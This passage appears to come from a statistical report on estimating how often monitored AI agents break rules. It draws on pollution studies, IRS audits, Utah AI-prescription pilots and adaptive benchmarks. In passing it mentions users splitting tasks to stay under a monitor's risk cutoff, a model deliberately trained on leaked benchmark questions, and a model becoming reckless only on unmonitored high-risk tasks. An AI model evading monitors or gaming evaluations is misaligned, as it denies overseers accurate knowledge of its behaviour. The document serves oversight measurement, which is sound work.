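A regression discontinuity could estimate the effect of tighter oversight when an AI monitor imposes it on agents whose risk score reaches a cutoff, such as 0.8. The analyst would compare agents that scored 0.81 with agents that scored 0.79. The comparison would fail if users learned the cutoff and split up their tasks to stay below it. Even if it succeeded, it would estimate the effect only for agents near 0.8, not for the riskiest ones.

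### Ships, planes and air pollution

When people's reasons for changing their exposure are unknown, it can help to use an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing exposure. Moretti and Neidell (2011), in *Pollution, Health, and Avoidance Behavior*, used daily boat traffic at the port of Los Angeles as an instrument for ozone. More boats mean more pollution, but residents are unlikely to stay indoors because the port is busy. Ozone forecasts were based on weather, sunlight and earlier ozone levels, so they would not have warned people about the extra pollution from that day's ships.

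In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of ozone = difference in illness between busy and quiet port days ÷ difference in ozone between those days.

For example, if busy days had 0.01 parts per million more ozone and 3% more hospital admissions, the estimated effect would be a 3% increase in admissions per 0.01 parts per million of ozone. The analyst doesn't need to know who usually stays indoors, as long as people behave the same on busy and quiet days.

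Moretti and Neidell estimated that ozone in Los Angeles caused at least $44 million a year in hospital costs for respiratory illness, and that avoiding ozone cost at least $11 million a year. A count of hospital admissions doesn't include the cost of avoidance, just as a count of incidents doesn't include what an operator spends on review or loses by withholding tasks.

Schlenker and Walker (2016), in *Airports, Air Pollution, and Contemporaneous Health*, used the time planes spent idling on the ground at California's 12 largest airports as an instrument for pollution. Their instrumental estimates of the harm from pollution were about ten times as large as the ordinary ones. Avoidance may not explain the whole gap, because monitoring stations measure only roughly what people nearby breathe, and random measurement error also makes ordinary estimates too small. An instrument can correct both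 problems, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how much people avoided pollution.

Local weather complicates this kind of study because it can both delay ships and planes and change pollution. Schlenker and Walker therefore used delays that began at large airports far away, since a snowstorm in Chicago can keep planes waiting in Los Angeles without directly changing the air there. Using these delays doubled their estimates. They also considered whether delays in California might cause delays on the East Coast, which would make the instrument depend on local conditions again. The results were similar when they used only morning delays in the East, before many flights from California could arrive.

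Gillingham and Huang (2021), in *Racial Disparities in the Health Effects from Air Pollution*, applied the same idea to ports by using storms that occurred far out in the ocean several days earlier. These storms delay ships without affecting the weather on shore, so they are a cleaner source of variation than raw port traffic. However, the study does not show that local weather seriously biased Moretti and Neidell's result.

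It is harder to be sure that port traffic isolates the effect of ozone. Gillingham and Huang found that a 1% increase in the tonnage of ships in port raised concentrations of the major air pollutants by 0.3% to 0.4% within 25 miles. If the other pollutants also make people ill, the instrument affects health through them as well as through ozone, and the $44 million includes some of their harm. Schlenker and Walker found that carbon monoxide caused most of the harm around airports, and their 2011 working paper ruled out ozone as the main cause. The mix of pollution around a port is different, so their finding doesn't refute the ozone estimate. The evidence that port pollution harms health is stronger than the evidence that ozone causes all of that harm.

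### What could serve as an instrument for AI oversight

A shortage of reviewers is the closest equivalent to a delayed ship. Suppose illness among staff reduces the share of agents under tight oversight by 20 percentage points in both groups, from 80% to 60% of flagged agents and from 20% to none of the others. In the 1,000-agent example, the overall share falls from 50% to 30%, and the incident rate rises from 7.8% to 9.0%. The estimated effect of tight oversight is

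(9.0 − 7.8) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 6 percentage points.

This estimate matches the difference between the weighted rates of 12% and 6%, and the analyst doesn't need to know why reviewers normally choose one agent over another. But with only one ordinary week and one week of shortage, its standard error is about 6 points, as large as the effect. Reducing the error to 2 points would take nearly ten times as much data.

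The result also depends on which agents the shortage affects. If managers drop tight oversight only for unflagged agents, the share under tight oversight falls from 50% to 40% and the incident rate rises only from 7.8% to 8.0%, which gives an estimated effect of 2 points. This is correct for unflagged agents, whose risk falls from 4% to 2% under tight oversight, but it understates the 10-point benefit for flagged ones. Effects can also differ between groups in pollution research. In California, Gillingham and Huang estimated that an extra ship in port for a year led to 3.0 hospital visits per thousand Black residents nearby and 1.0 per thousand white residents.

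Even an accurate average effect does not directly give the rate without tightening, which is 12%. Half of the agents normally have tight oversight, so adding half of the 6-point effect to the recorded 7.8% gives only 10.8%. This is too low because the operator tightens oversight mainly for flagged agents, for whom tightening has a larger effect than average. To get 12%, an analyst would have to estimate the effect separately for flagged and unflagged agents.

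Several events could change oversight for reasons unrelated to an agent's behavior, but each could mislead under some conditions.

| Source of variation | When it could work | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer shortages | Illness or an unrelated project takes staff away | A wave of incidents overloads the staff |
| Strict and lenient reviewers | A rota assigns agents to whoever is on duty | Managers send risky agents to strict reviewers |
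| Staggered safeguard updates | Customers get the update on dates set in advance | The riskiest customers get it first, or a new model arrives with it |
| Monitoring outages | A fault elsewhere disables the monitor | The fault also disrupts the agent's work |

Holidays change the tasks users submit as well as the number of reviewers, which limits their usefulness. Reviewer shortages and differences in how strict reviewers are also affect how many incidents people notice, so the outcome should be measured using a source that doesn't depend on those reviewers, such as damage found later or an audit that follows a fixed procedure.

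Staggered software updates avoid some of these problems because they can change the safeguards without changing the staff or how incidents are counted. Anthropic's move to auto mode, which became the default on some Claude Code plans before others, was partly an update of this kind. An update that follows a sudden rise in incidents is a poor instrument even if it reaches everyone on the same day, because incidents may fall afterwards only because the earlier week was unusually bad.

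The airport study suggests looking for more distant causes of reviewer shortages. If one pool of reviewers serves several products, a crisis in a product that uses an unrelated model could draw reviewers away from the agents under study. A crisis in a product that uses the same model would be unsuitable, because a fault in the model could cause both the shortage and the incidents. Schlenker and Walker also checked that airport delays did not predict bone fractures or appendicitis, which pollution should not cause. An AI operator could similarly check that a shortage does not predict the difficulty of tasks submitted before it began.

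A recent flag or incident can never serve as an instrument for oversight, because it changes oversight by providing evidence about the agent. If staffing or scheduling doesn't happen to vary oversight in a suitable way, the operator can create the variation by randomly choosing some agents for closer review.

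## Tax audits: targeted and random inspection

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims most of its audits at tax returns that look suspicious, because those audits recover the most unpaid tax. Under its National Research Program, it also audits a much smaller number of randomly chosen returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. People who check AI transcripts for violations face the same choice between reading the suspicious ones and reading a random sample.

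The money recovered by targeted audits is a poor measure of compliance because it depends on how well the agency picks its targets. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used past audit results to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Random selection recovered $12.7 million over nine years, while always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million. Both methods chose from the same taxpayers, so the difference came entirely from the selection. An agency with better prediction software could therefore recover more money in a year when compliance got worse.

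### The tax gap and what auditors miss

The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and the amount they pay voluntarily and on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports the IRS's estimate of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or about 15% of all tax owed. The part of the estimate that covers individual income tax comes from the random audits. Traditionally, the IRS grouped returns by features such as reported income and self-employment, drew some at random from each group, and weighted the results to match the national mix of returns. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers a few specific issues.

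The sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. In 2024, officials expected it to stay at 4,000. The IRS draws only 1,500 of the 4,000 at random from all returns, and picks the other 2,500 with AI models that predict which audits will lead to a large tax change. If each return is as informative as before, 1,500 random audits give a margin of error about three times as wide as 14,200 did.

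For tax year 2022, the IRS projected a tax gap of $696 billion and announced that voluntary compliance "remains steady". But the projection relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for how people filed in 2022. A compliance rate carried forward from old audits will look steady even if taxpayers have become less honest. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has delayed the update planned for fall 2025. An AI operator would make the same mistake by applying last year's violation rates to this year's mix of tasks and reporting that the model had not changed.

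Random selection also does not correct for violations that the auditor overlooks. The IRS compares examiners who audit similar returns, estimates what the best of them would have found in every audit, and raises the total to match. GAO reports that this adjustment increases the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners find about half of the underreporting. For sole proprietors, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

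Nobody knows whether the adjustment is too large or too small. Even the best examiners may miss some kinds of evasion, which would make it too small, but the examiners who seem best may also wrongly reject legitimate claims, which would make it too large. In a trial with taxpayers with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did. The smaller sample makes the adjustment harder, because the method generally needs each examiner to audit at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. The IRS publishes no margin of error for the tax gap.

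Officials told GAO that they cannot check the adjustment by auditing the same taxpayer twice. AI operators can easily do a similar check by giving the same transcripts to two reviewers who don't see each other's results. If each finds 40 violations and 32 are the same, the first reviewer found 80% of the second reviewer's violations. If the first reviewer also found about 80% of all violations, the total is about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. This estimate is too low if some violations are hard for any reviewer to see, and the IRS method has the same weakness.

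### Estimating violations in 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers find 40 violations among them. The reviewers also read a random 1% of the other 9,800, or 98 transcripts, and find one more. Each of the 98 represents 100 unflagged transcripts, so the estimated total is

40 + 1 × 100 = 140 violations, or 1.4%.

Using only the flagged cases, an analyst would get a rate of 0.4% by dividing by all 10,000 transcripts, or 20% by dividing by the 200 flagged ones. The first figure is correct only if the monitor missed nothing, and the second only if the flagged transcripts are typical of all 10,000.

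The estimate of 140 is very uncertain because most of it comes from a single transcript. One violation in 98 is compatible with a rate from 0.03% to 5.6% among the unflagged transcripts, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 43 to 580. The estimate would have been 40 if the reviewers had found no violations in the sample, and 240 if they had found two. They would have to read about 1,300 of the unflagged transcripts to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point. The small sample still shows that the monitor misses some violations, but probably no more than several hundred.

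Changing the monitor's threshold alters the figures from flagged cases even when the model stays the same. The table is based on an assumed true total of 140 violations in the 10,000 transcripts.

| Transcripts flagged | Violations among them | Share of flagged transcripts | Share of all transcripts | Violations not flagged | Average combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.3% | 110 | 1.4% |
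| 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.4% | 100 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 60 | 12% | 0.6% | 80 | 1.4% |

If the operator lowers the threshold so that the monitor flags 500 transcripts instead of 200, the number of known violations rises by half, while the share of flagged transcripts with a violation falls from 20% to 12%. A manager looking at the number could conclude that the model had gotten worse, while one looking at the share could conclude that it had improved. The combined estimate still averages 1.4%, though the estimate from any single sample could be far off.

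Reading a random sample of transcripts cannot measure the rate of very rare events. Reading 3,000 random transcripts without finding a violation rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A targeted search is the only practical way to find incidents as rare as the ones Anthropic looked for in about 481 million transcripts, but nobody can tell from the search alone how many it missed.

### Choosing audits that raise money and measure compliance

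Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tried to make one set of audits serve both purposes. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, repeats these steps each year:

1. A statistical model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. The software groups returns with similar predictions into bins and gives bins with higher predictions a higher chance of selection. One setting controls how strongly it favors them.
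3. The software draws a bin at random, then a return at random from that bin, and repeats this until it has used up the year's audits.
4. The analyst applies inverse-probability weighting, so a return with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50.
5. The new results go into the model's training data.

Because every return has a known chance of selection, the weighted average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only reduce the precision of the average and the amount of money the audits recover. The designers can also set a minimum chance of selection for every bin, so that no single return gets a very large weight.

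The researchers tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the complete population. Each year the software chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 items of information about each. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the first two years' choices were random. The researchers repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the compliance estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed almost nothing |
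|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

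With the last setting, adaptive bins recovered 3.2 times as much as random selection, and the estimates varied about 1.7 times as much. The 600 audits therefore gave an estimate about as precise as 216 random audits would. This trade-off suits an agency that needs both revenue and an estimate, but it is a poor one for an agency that mainly wants to know the compliance rate.

Henderson and colleagues reject the model-based estimates because they consider the lack of a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. This is a reasonable position for official statistics, but an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. If the average error and the spread are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, a typical miss is about 25% for the last method and 10% for the model-based estimate with some random audits. An AI operator who wants the best guess for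 one month might therefore prefer the model-based estimate. But its 6.1% error could grow when the model under supervision changes, which is when the operator needs the estimate.

The study treats the examiners' findings as the truth, although they probably missed about half of the underreported tax. It also selected about 6% of the available returns each year, far more than the IRS can audit. With a smaller share, the weights would be larger and the estimates less precise.

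The IRS now wants to combine its random audits with ordinary targeted ones to make up for the smaller random sample. The probability that a return is selected for a targeted audit isn't known, so the agency can't use it to weight the results. It would have to use a model to predict what it would have found by auditing the other returns.

AI operators can use the same idea on unflagged transcripts. In the example with 100 unflagged violations, suppose 80 are among 800 transcripts that the monitor rated slightly suspicious, and 20 are among the remaining 9,000. Reading 98 at random from all 9,800 gives a standard error of about 99 violations. Reading 49 from each group and weighting the results reduces it to about 70, as doubling the random sample would. The drawback is that finding a single violation among the 9,000 would add about 184 to the estimate.

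### Plain averages when earlier results guide the search

Reviewers look harder where they have already found something. This biases a plain average, even if they choose transcripts at random within each category and make no mistakes.

Suppose 10% of the transcripts in some category contain a violation. Reviewers read ten, stop if they find nothing, and otherwise read 90 more. The chance of finding nothing in the first ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and in that case they record a rate of zero. The expected recorded rate is

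(10 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 90 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 6.9%.

The estimate is too low because reviewers stop reading when the first ten contain no violations, which leaves the estimated rate at zero. When the first ten contain unusually many, reviewers read another 90, which brings the estimated rate back toward 10%.

As when counting what follows a streak, pooling the results fixes this only if every category has the same rate. Suppose half of the categories have a rate of 2% and half have 18%, so the true average is 10% if the categories are equally large. Reviewers read about 26 transcripts on average in a low-rate category and 88 in a high-rate one. Pooling therefore gives 14.3%, while averaging the recorded rates gives 8.2%. Using only the first ten transcripts from each category would give an unbiased answer, because reviewers read those whatever they found. Weighting can't make use of the later transcripts,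 because reviewers never read further in a category with no early finds.

A prediction model trained on the audits it selected can make a similar error. If it wrongly gives a type of return a low score, the agency stops auditing those returns, and the model never receives the results that would correct it. In Henderson and colleagues' test, adding a few random audits reduced the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%.

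### Utah's AI prescriptions for acne

A pilot in Utah reduces human review of an AI system as results come in. Nolla Health's app gives adults initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments without an office visit. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not cover severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

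ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages of physician review. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then issues prescriptions directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app escalates. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample in the last stage and mentions only one physician in the first.

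If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. The table is based on the assumptions that "up to 500" includes the first 100 patients and that the last stage has 1,000 patients a month.

| Cases reviewed without an error | Number | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 100 | 3.0% |
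| Second stage | 400 | 0.7% |
| First two stages together | 500 | 0.6% |
| Last stage, one month | 100 | 3.0% |
| Last stage, six months | 600 | 0.5% |

One month of sampling is therefore no more informative than the first stage. Six months of samples combined are better evidence than the first 500 patients, but only if the app and its patients stay much the same. An error-free weekly sample of 25 would rule out only error rates above 11%.

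A record with no errors is unlikely if "error" includes every disagreement with a physician. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot. At exactly 96%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases is under 2%. In another Utah pilot, which covers prescription renewals, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The table is more relevant to serious errors, where its limits are not very reassuring. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious adverse event, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

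The first stage cannot properly test for adverse events, because the physicians can stop a harmful prescription before the patient gets it. A lack of adverse events at that stage is partly due to the physicians. Their rate of agreement is a better measure of the AI. Two independent reviews would also show how often one physician misses a problem that the other catches, and the state could use that figure to adjust the later stages, when a single physician reviews each case.

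The 95% requirement also makes the first-stage result look better than it should. If physicians would agree with the system 93% of the time in the long run, the system has a 29% chance of reaching 95% on 100 cases. Systems with that long-run rate that pass would score 95.9% on average, almost three points too high. The second stage corrects for this if the state judges that stage only on new cases. The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter test for a third pilot, run by the company Legion. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, followed by random monthly sampling.

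In its last stage, Nolla Health reviews all suspicious cases and a sample of the rest, as in the transcript example. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients in a month have a side effect or an escalation, and review finds five errors among them. If a random tenth of the other 950 contains one error, the estimate is 5 + 10 = 15 errors, or 1.5%. Dividing the six known errors by the 145 reviewed cases would give 4.1%. The calculation works only if the company chooses the 10% at random and records which cases came from the sample.

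### What random review costs

Random review uses time that reviewers could spend on suspicious cases. If a team can read only 200 transcripts, it can read all 200 flagged ones and find 40 violations. If it instead reads the 100 most suspicious and 100 random others, it finds about 31, according to the threshold table. The team finds about nine fewer violations but can estimate what the monitor misses. That is probably worth it when each violation does little harm, but not when one missed case could be a serious attack. In that case, an operator could read every flagged transcript and pay for extra reviewers to read the random ones.

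Most people whose records come up in a random sample have done nothing wrong. In the tax simulation, 53% of random audits changed the tax by less than $200, compared with 37% of the most targeted ones. Audits that find little still burden honest taxpayers and can affect how well they comply afterwards. When a stranger reads a user's conversation with an AI model, the user has no work to do but loses some privacy and may never find out. Operators can reduce this loss of privacy by removing names before review, limiting who sees the text, or sampling only from their own staff's use. Sampling only staff would give a biased estimate for customers if staff and customers give the model different work.

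Utah's rules protect patients' data but could make outside checking harder. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla Health to share individual records with state-vetted auditors only after removing patients' identities. Nolla's app chooses treatment partly based on a scan of the patient's face from five angles. An auditor may need those pictures to judge whether the prescription was right, but a face is hard to anonymize without hiding some of the skin.

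Sampling also leaves most cases unchecked. If 1% of 1,000 monthly prescriptions are wrong and a physician reviews a random tenth, about nine of the ten errors go unseen unless the patient reports a problem or the app escalates the case. This is probably acceptable for a mild acne cream, since patients can usually see that it isn't working and can message a physician at any time. It would be much riskier for a drug that slowly damages the liver, because patients could feel well until the damage was serious.

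## Adaptive tests: scores when question difficulty follows the answers

A random audit gives a fair estimate because earlier results have no influence on which returns the auditor picks. A computerized adaptive test can also measure ability well, even though it chooses questions based on earlier answers. The software makes the next question harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, so strong and weak candidates both answer about half of the questions correctly. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) gives two American admission tests, the GRE and the GMAT, as examples.

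### The Rasch model

The test recovers ability by taking into account how hard each question was. The simplest way to do this is the model that Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability a and difficulty d:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

Suppose a model with ability 0 gets questions of difficulty 0. It then improves to ability 2, and the software gives it questions of difficulty 2.

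| | Questions of difficulty 0 | Questions of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 0 | 50% correct | 12% correct |
| Model with ability 2 | 88% correct | 50% correct |

The model scores 50% both times, although it would now get 88% on the old questions. The ability estimate does reflect the gain, rising from 0 to 2. It is the value of a at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, and for 50 correct out of 100 that value is 0 on the old questions and 2 on the new ones.

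Scoring an adaptive test requires question difficulties on a common scale. Test makers usually get them by giving the questions to many people beforehand and estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Without that step, an analyst who saw a model score 50% on two tests couldn't tell whether the model had improved and the second test was harder, or neither had changed.

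Matching question difficulty to the model's ability also makes the estimate more precise. Each answer contributes P(1 − P) of statistical information, where P is the chance of a correct answer. This reaches its maximum of 1/4 when P is 50%, so 100 well-matched questions give a standard error of 0.2. A model with ability 2 would have to answer about 240 questions of difficulty 0 to be measured with the same precision. Chang and Ying proved that under the Rasch model, the estimate from an adaptive test converges to the true ability as the number of questions grows.

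### When the selection rule can be ignored

The estimate above makes no use of the rule that selected the questions. To see why this is legitimate, write dₖ for the difficulty of question k and yₖ for the answer. For a given ability a, the probability of the whole record is

P(record | a) = Π P(yₖ | a, dₖ) × Π P(dₖ | earlier questions and answers).

The second product describes the selection rule. It does not contain the ability a, because the software chose each question from the recorded answers alone. It therefore cancels when the analyst compares how likely the record is at different abilities. If a model gets five out of ten questions of difficulty 2 right, that record is about 77 times as likely at ability 2 as at ability 0, whichever rule of this kind the software used.

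Statisticians call such a rule ignorable. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) examines when this holds for adaptive tests, time limits, skipped questions and tests that let candidates choose their tasks.

The answers in an adaptive test seem to depend on one another, since a hard question late in the test suggests that earlier answers were correct. This appears to conflict with the independence assumed in the first product. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolve the conflict by describing the selection of questions separately from the answers. Once the analyst knows the ability and the question, earlier answers don't help predict the next one.

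The argument fails when the answer a model would have given affects whether that answer is missing. If a model with ability 0 skips every question it would get wrong, all its recorded answers are correct, and the Rasch estimate of its ability rises without limit.

Choosing questions based on outside information, such as giving harder ones to pupils who did well last year, is less harmful. If the difficulties are already known, each pupil's answers still follow the Rasch formula, so the ability estimates remain sound. Problems arise when an analyst uses the same answers to estimate the difficulties. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn simulated both kinds of selection in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*. When earlier answers had determined the questions, treating all test takers as one population gave accurate results, while modeling the groups given easy, medium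 and hard questions as separate populations introduced bias. When outside information had determined the questions, the reverse was true.

The average estimate from a short test can also be wrong even when the rule is ignorable. The reviewers who stopped after ten clean transcripts followed an ignorable rule, but their average was too low. Even a long test can give a wrong estimate under a richer model that gives each question a discrimination, a number for how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers. Chang and Ying constructed a case in which discrimination grows without limit during the test. After an unlucky start, the estimate moves in such small steps that it may never reach the true ability.

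Finally, the questions have to measure one ability. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, warns that the questions an adaptive test selects may no longer represent the full benchmark. If the hard questions are mostly algebra and the easy ones mostly arithmetic, a model that improves only at arithmetic will soon get mostly algebra questions, and its single ability estimate won't describe either skill well.

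### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

Researchers have recently applied adaptive testing to language models, mainly to save money. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the published results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many points during training, choosing each question to be the most informative one at the model's current ability estimate.

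This method was compared with random questions on two measures: how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much the results fluctuated from one training checkpoint to the next. Lower is better on both.

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
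| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers. With 500 questions, adaptive selection hardly improved the ranks further, but it still halved the fluctuation. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 questions from the MMLU benchmark contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

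The ability estimate also showed progress that was not visible in the raw score. During the last 30% of one model's training, its estimated ability kept improving, but its share of correct answers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, no longer clearly rose. This was because the model already got most of the questions right.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system that uses more than 3,000 models for calibration and stops testing when the calculated standard error is small enough. It needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. A random set of 100 questions gave an average error of 0.240. But the target standard error for ATLAS was 0.1, which would normally mean an average error of about 0.08, so its estimates on this benchmark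 seem to have been less certain than it calculated.

Other work has found that adaptive tests can require much less testing when the aim is only to rank models. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the method to tasks with graded scores. Using 2% of the testing budget, it reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than random sampling.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring propensity. It scored responses for safety rather than correctness and estimated a "latent safety ability" for each model on six benchmarks. Where adaptive selection could closely reproduce the full ranking, it cut the number of questions by at least 80%, and by up to 99.9% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated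 abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

Those differences near the top should be read cautiously. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a safety score of 99.9% means a single unsafe response, so one more or one fewer could change the estimate considerably. One of the six benchmarks also counts a wrong answer about dangerous biology as safe, so a model can look safe because it doesn't know the right answer. Even with a correct ranking, an operator would not know how often any model misbehaves.

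### Difficulties that are wrong for the model under test

All these methods assume that a question is as hard for a new model as for the models used in calibration. A leaked question breaks this assumption because it is easy for a model that saw it in training. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions at every level of difficulty. An adaptive test settles at the difficulty where the model gets half of its answers right, which is now about 0.5 above the model's true ability. If the model has memorized more than half of the questions at every level, no such difficulty exists, and the test moves up to the hardest questions available.

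In practice, leaks may matter little for comparing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models did on original and reworded questions from four fixed benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no public model moved more than three places. A model deliberately trained on leaked mathematics questions fell 17 places, which shows that the method could detect cheating. But a ranking holds up only when leaks help all the models about equally. Leaks are a bigger problem for someone tracking one model over time, because a new version may have been trained on questions that the old version was not.

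Adaptive selection can make leaks more likely by using some questions far more often than others. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, describes this problem for tests that always choose the most informative question. ATLAS reduces the problem by choosing at random among the five most informative questions.

Calibration also goes out of date. When ATLAS used only models released before May 2024 to calibrate a science benchmark, its average error on later models was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that questions no calibration model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot distinguish among them when a stronger model takes it.

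Question difficulties measured on people are a poor substitute for difficulties measured on models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four sets of exam questions. The resulting difficulties correlated at only 0.13 to 0.39 with those measured on people. The lowest correlation was for medical licensing questions, where more than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the questions that people found hardest. The correlation is low partly because nearly every model found so many questions easy that there was little variation to compare. Even so, an analyst who used the human difficulties would credit a model with a large gain whenever the test moved to questions that are hard only for people.

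### From test questions to supervised tasks

Some AI monitors select the oversight setting using only recorded results, as an adaptive test selects its questions. Claude Code's auto mode does this by counting blocked actions. Reviewers who act on unrecorded impressions don't meet this condition. Fable 5's classifiers are a harder case because they can divert a task halfway through. If the steps that trigger a diversion also affect whether the model would have succeeded, a diverted task resembles a question a candidate skipped because it was going badly.

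An adaptive test changes only the next question, whereas a monitor may respond to a mistake by helping the model and marking it more strictly. Knowing the difficulty of the tasks does not correct for either response, so the analyst would still need to estimate separately how many violations reviewers miss and how many they prevent.

The difficulty of a task is rarely known, since most tasks are new and only one model attempts them. An operator could predict difficulty from a task's features, as researchers did for basketball shots, or have several other models attempt a sample of old tasks under one fixed oversight setting. But the estimate is rough when only a few models are used. Ability and difficulty play symmetrical roles in the Rasch formula, so the standard error of one task's difficulty is at best 2 ÷ √m after m models have tried it. That is 0.67 with nine models and 0.2 with 100.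 A more elaborate formula may not help. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used nine reference models, and a simple Rasch-type formula predicted unseen results better than richer ones in three of four categories. Operators would probably do better to estimate difficulty for whole kinds of tasks, because they could then combine many results.

Monitors also tend to leave a model with the least informative tasks, because they move it toward tasks on which it rarely does wrong. An adaptive test, by contrast, moves a candidate toward questions with a 50% chance of failure. At a violation rate of 2%, each task provides 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.25, or about a thirteenth, of the information in such a question.

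Withheld tasks provide no information at all, so any estimate for them has to come from the tasks the model did. In the example of the recorded rate that stayed at 2%, the model originally broke a rule on 1% of low-risk tasks and 3% of high-risk ones. The odds of a violation were therefore about 3.06 times as high on high-risk tasks. After the update, the low-risk rate doubled to 2% and the operator withheld the high-risk tasks. Under the Rasch model, the ratio of the odds stays the same, which gives

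odds on high-risk tasks = 3.06 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0625, or a rate of 5.9%.

The true rate in the example was 6%, so the calculation recovers nearly all of the hidden change. With real data, the estimate would be much less certain. Ten violations in 500 low-risk tasks are compatible with a rate from about 1% to 3.6%, and the estimate for high-risk tasks would then range from about 3% (no change) to 10%.

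The calculation also assumes that one underlying tendency governs both kinds of task. If the update had made the model reckless only on high-risk tasks, the low-risk tasks would not show it, and the estimate would be far too low. To check this assumption, the operator needs results from some high-risk tasks, which the model could attempt in an isolated copy of the system.
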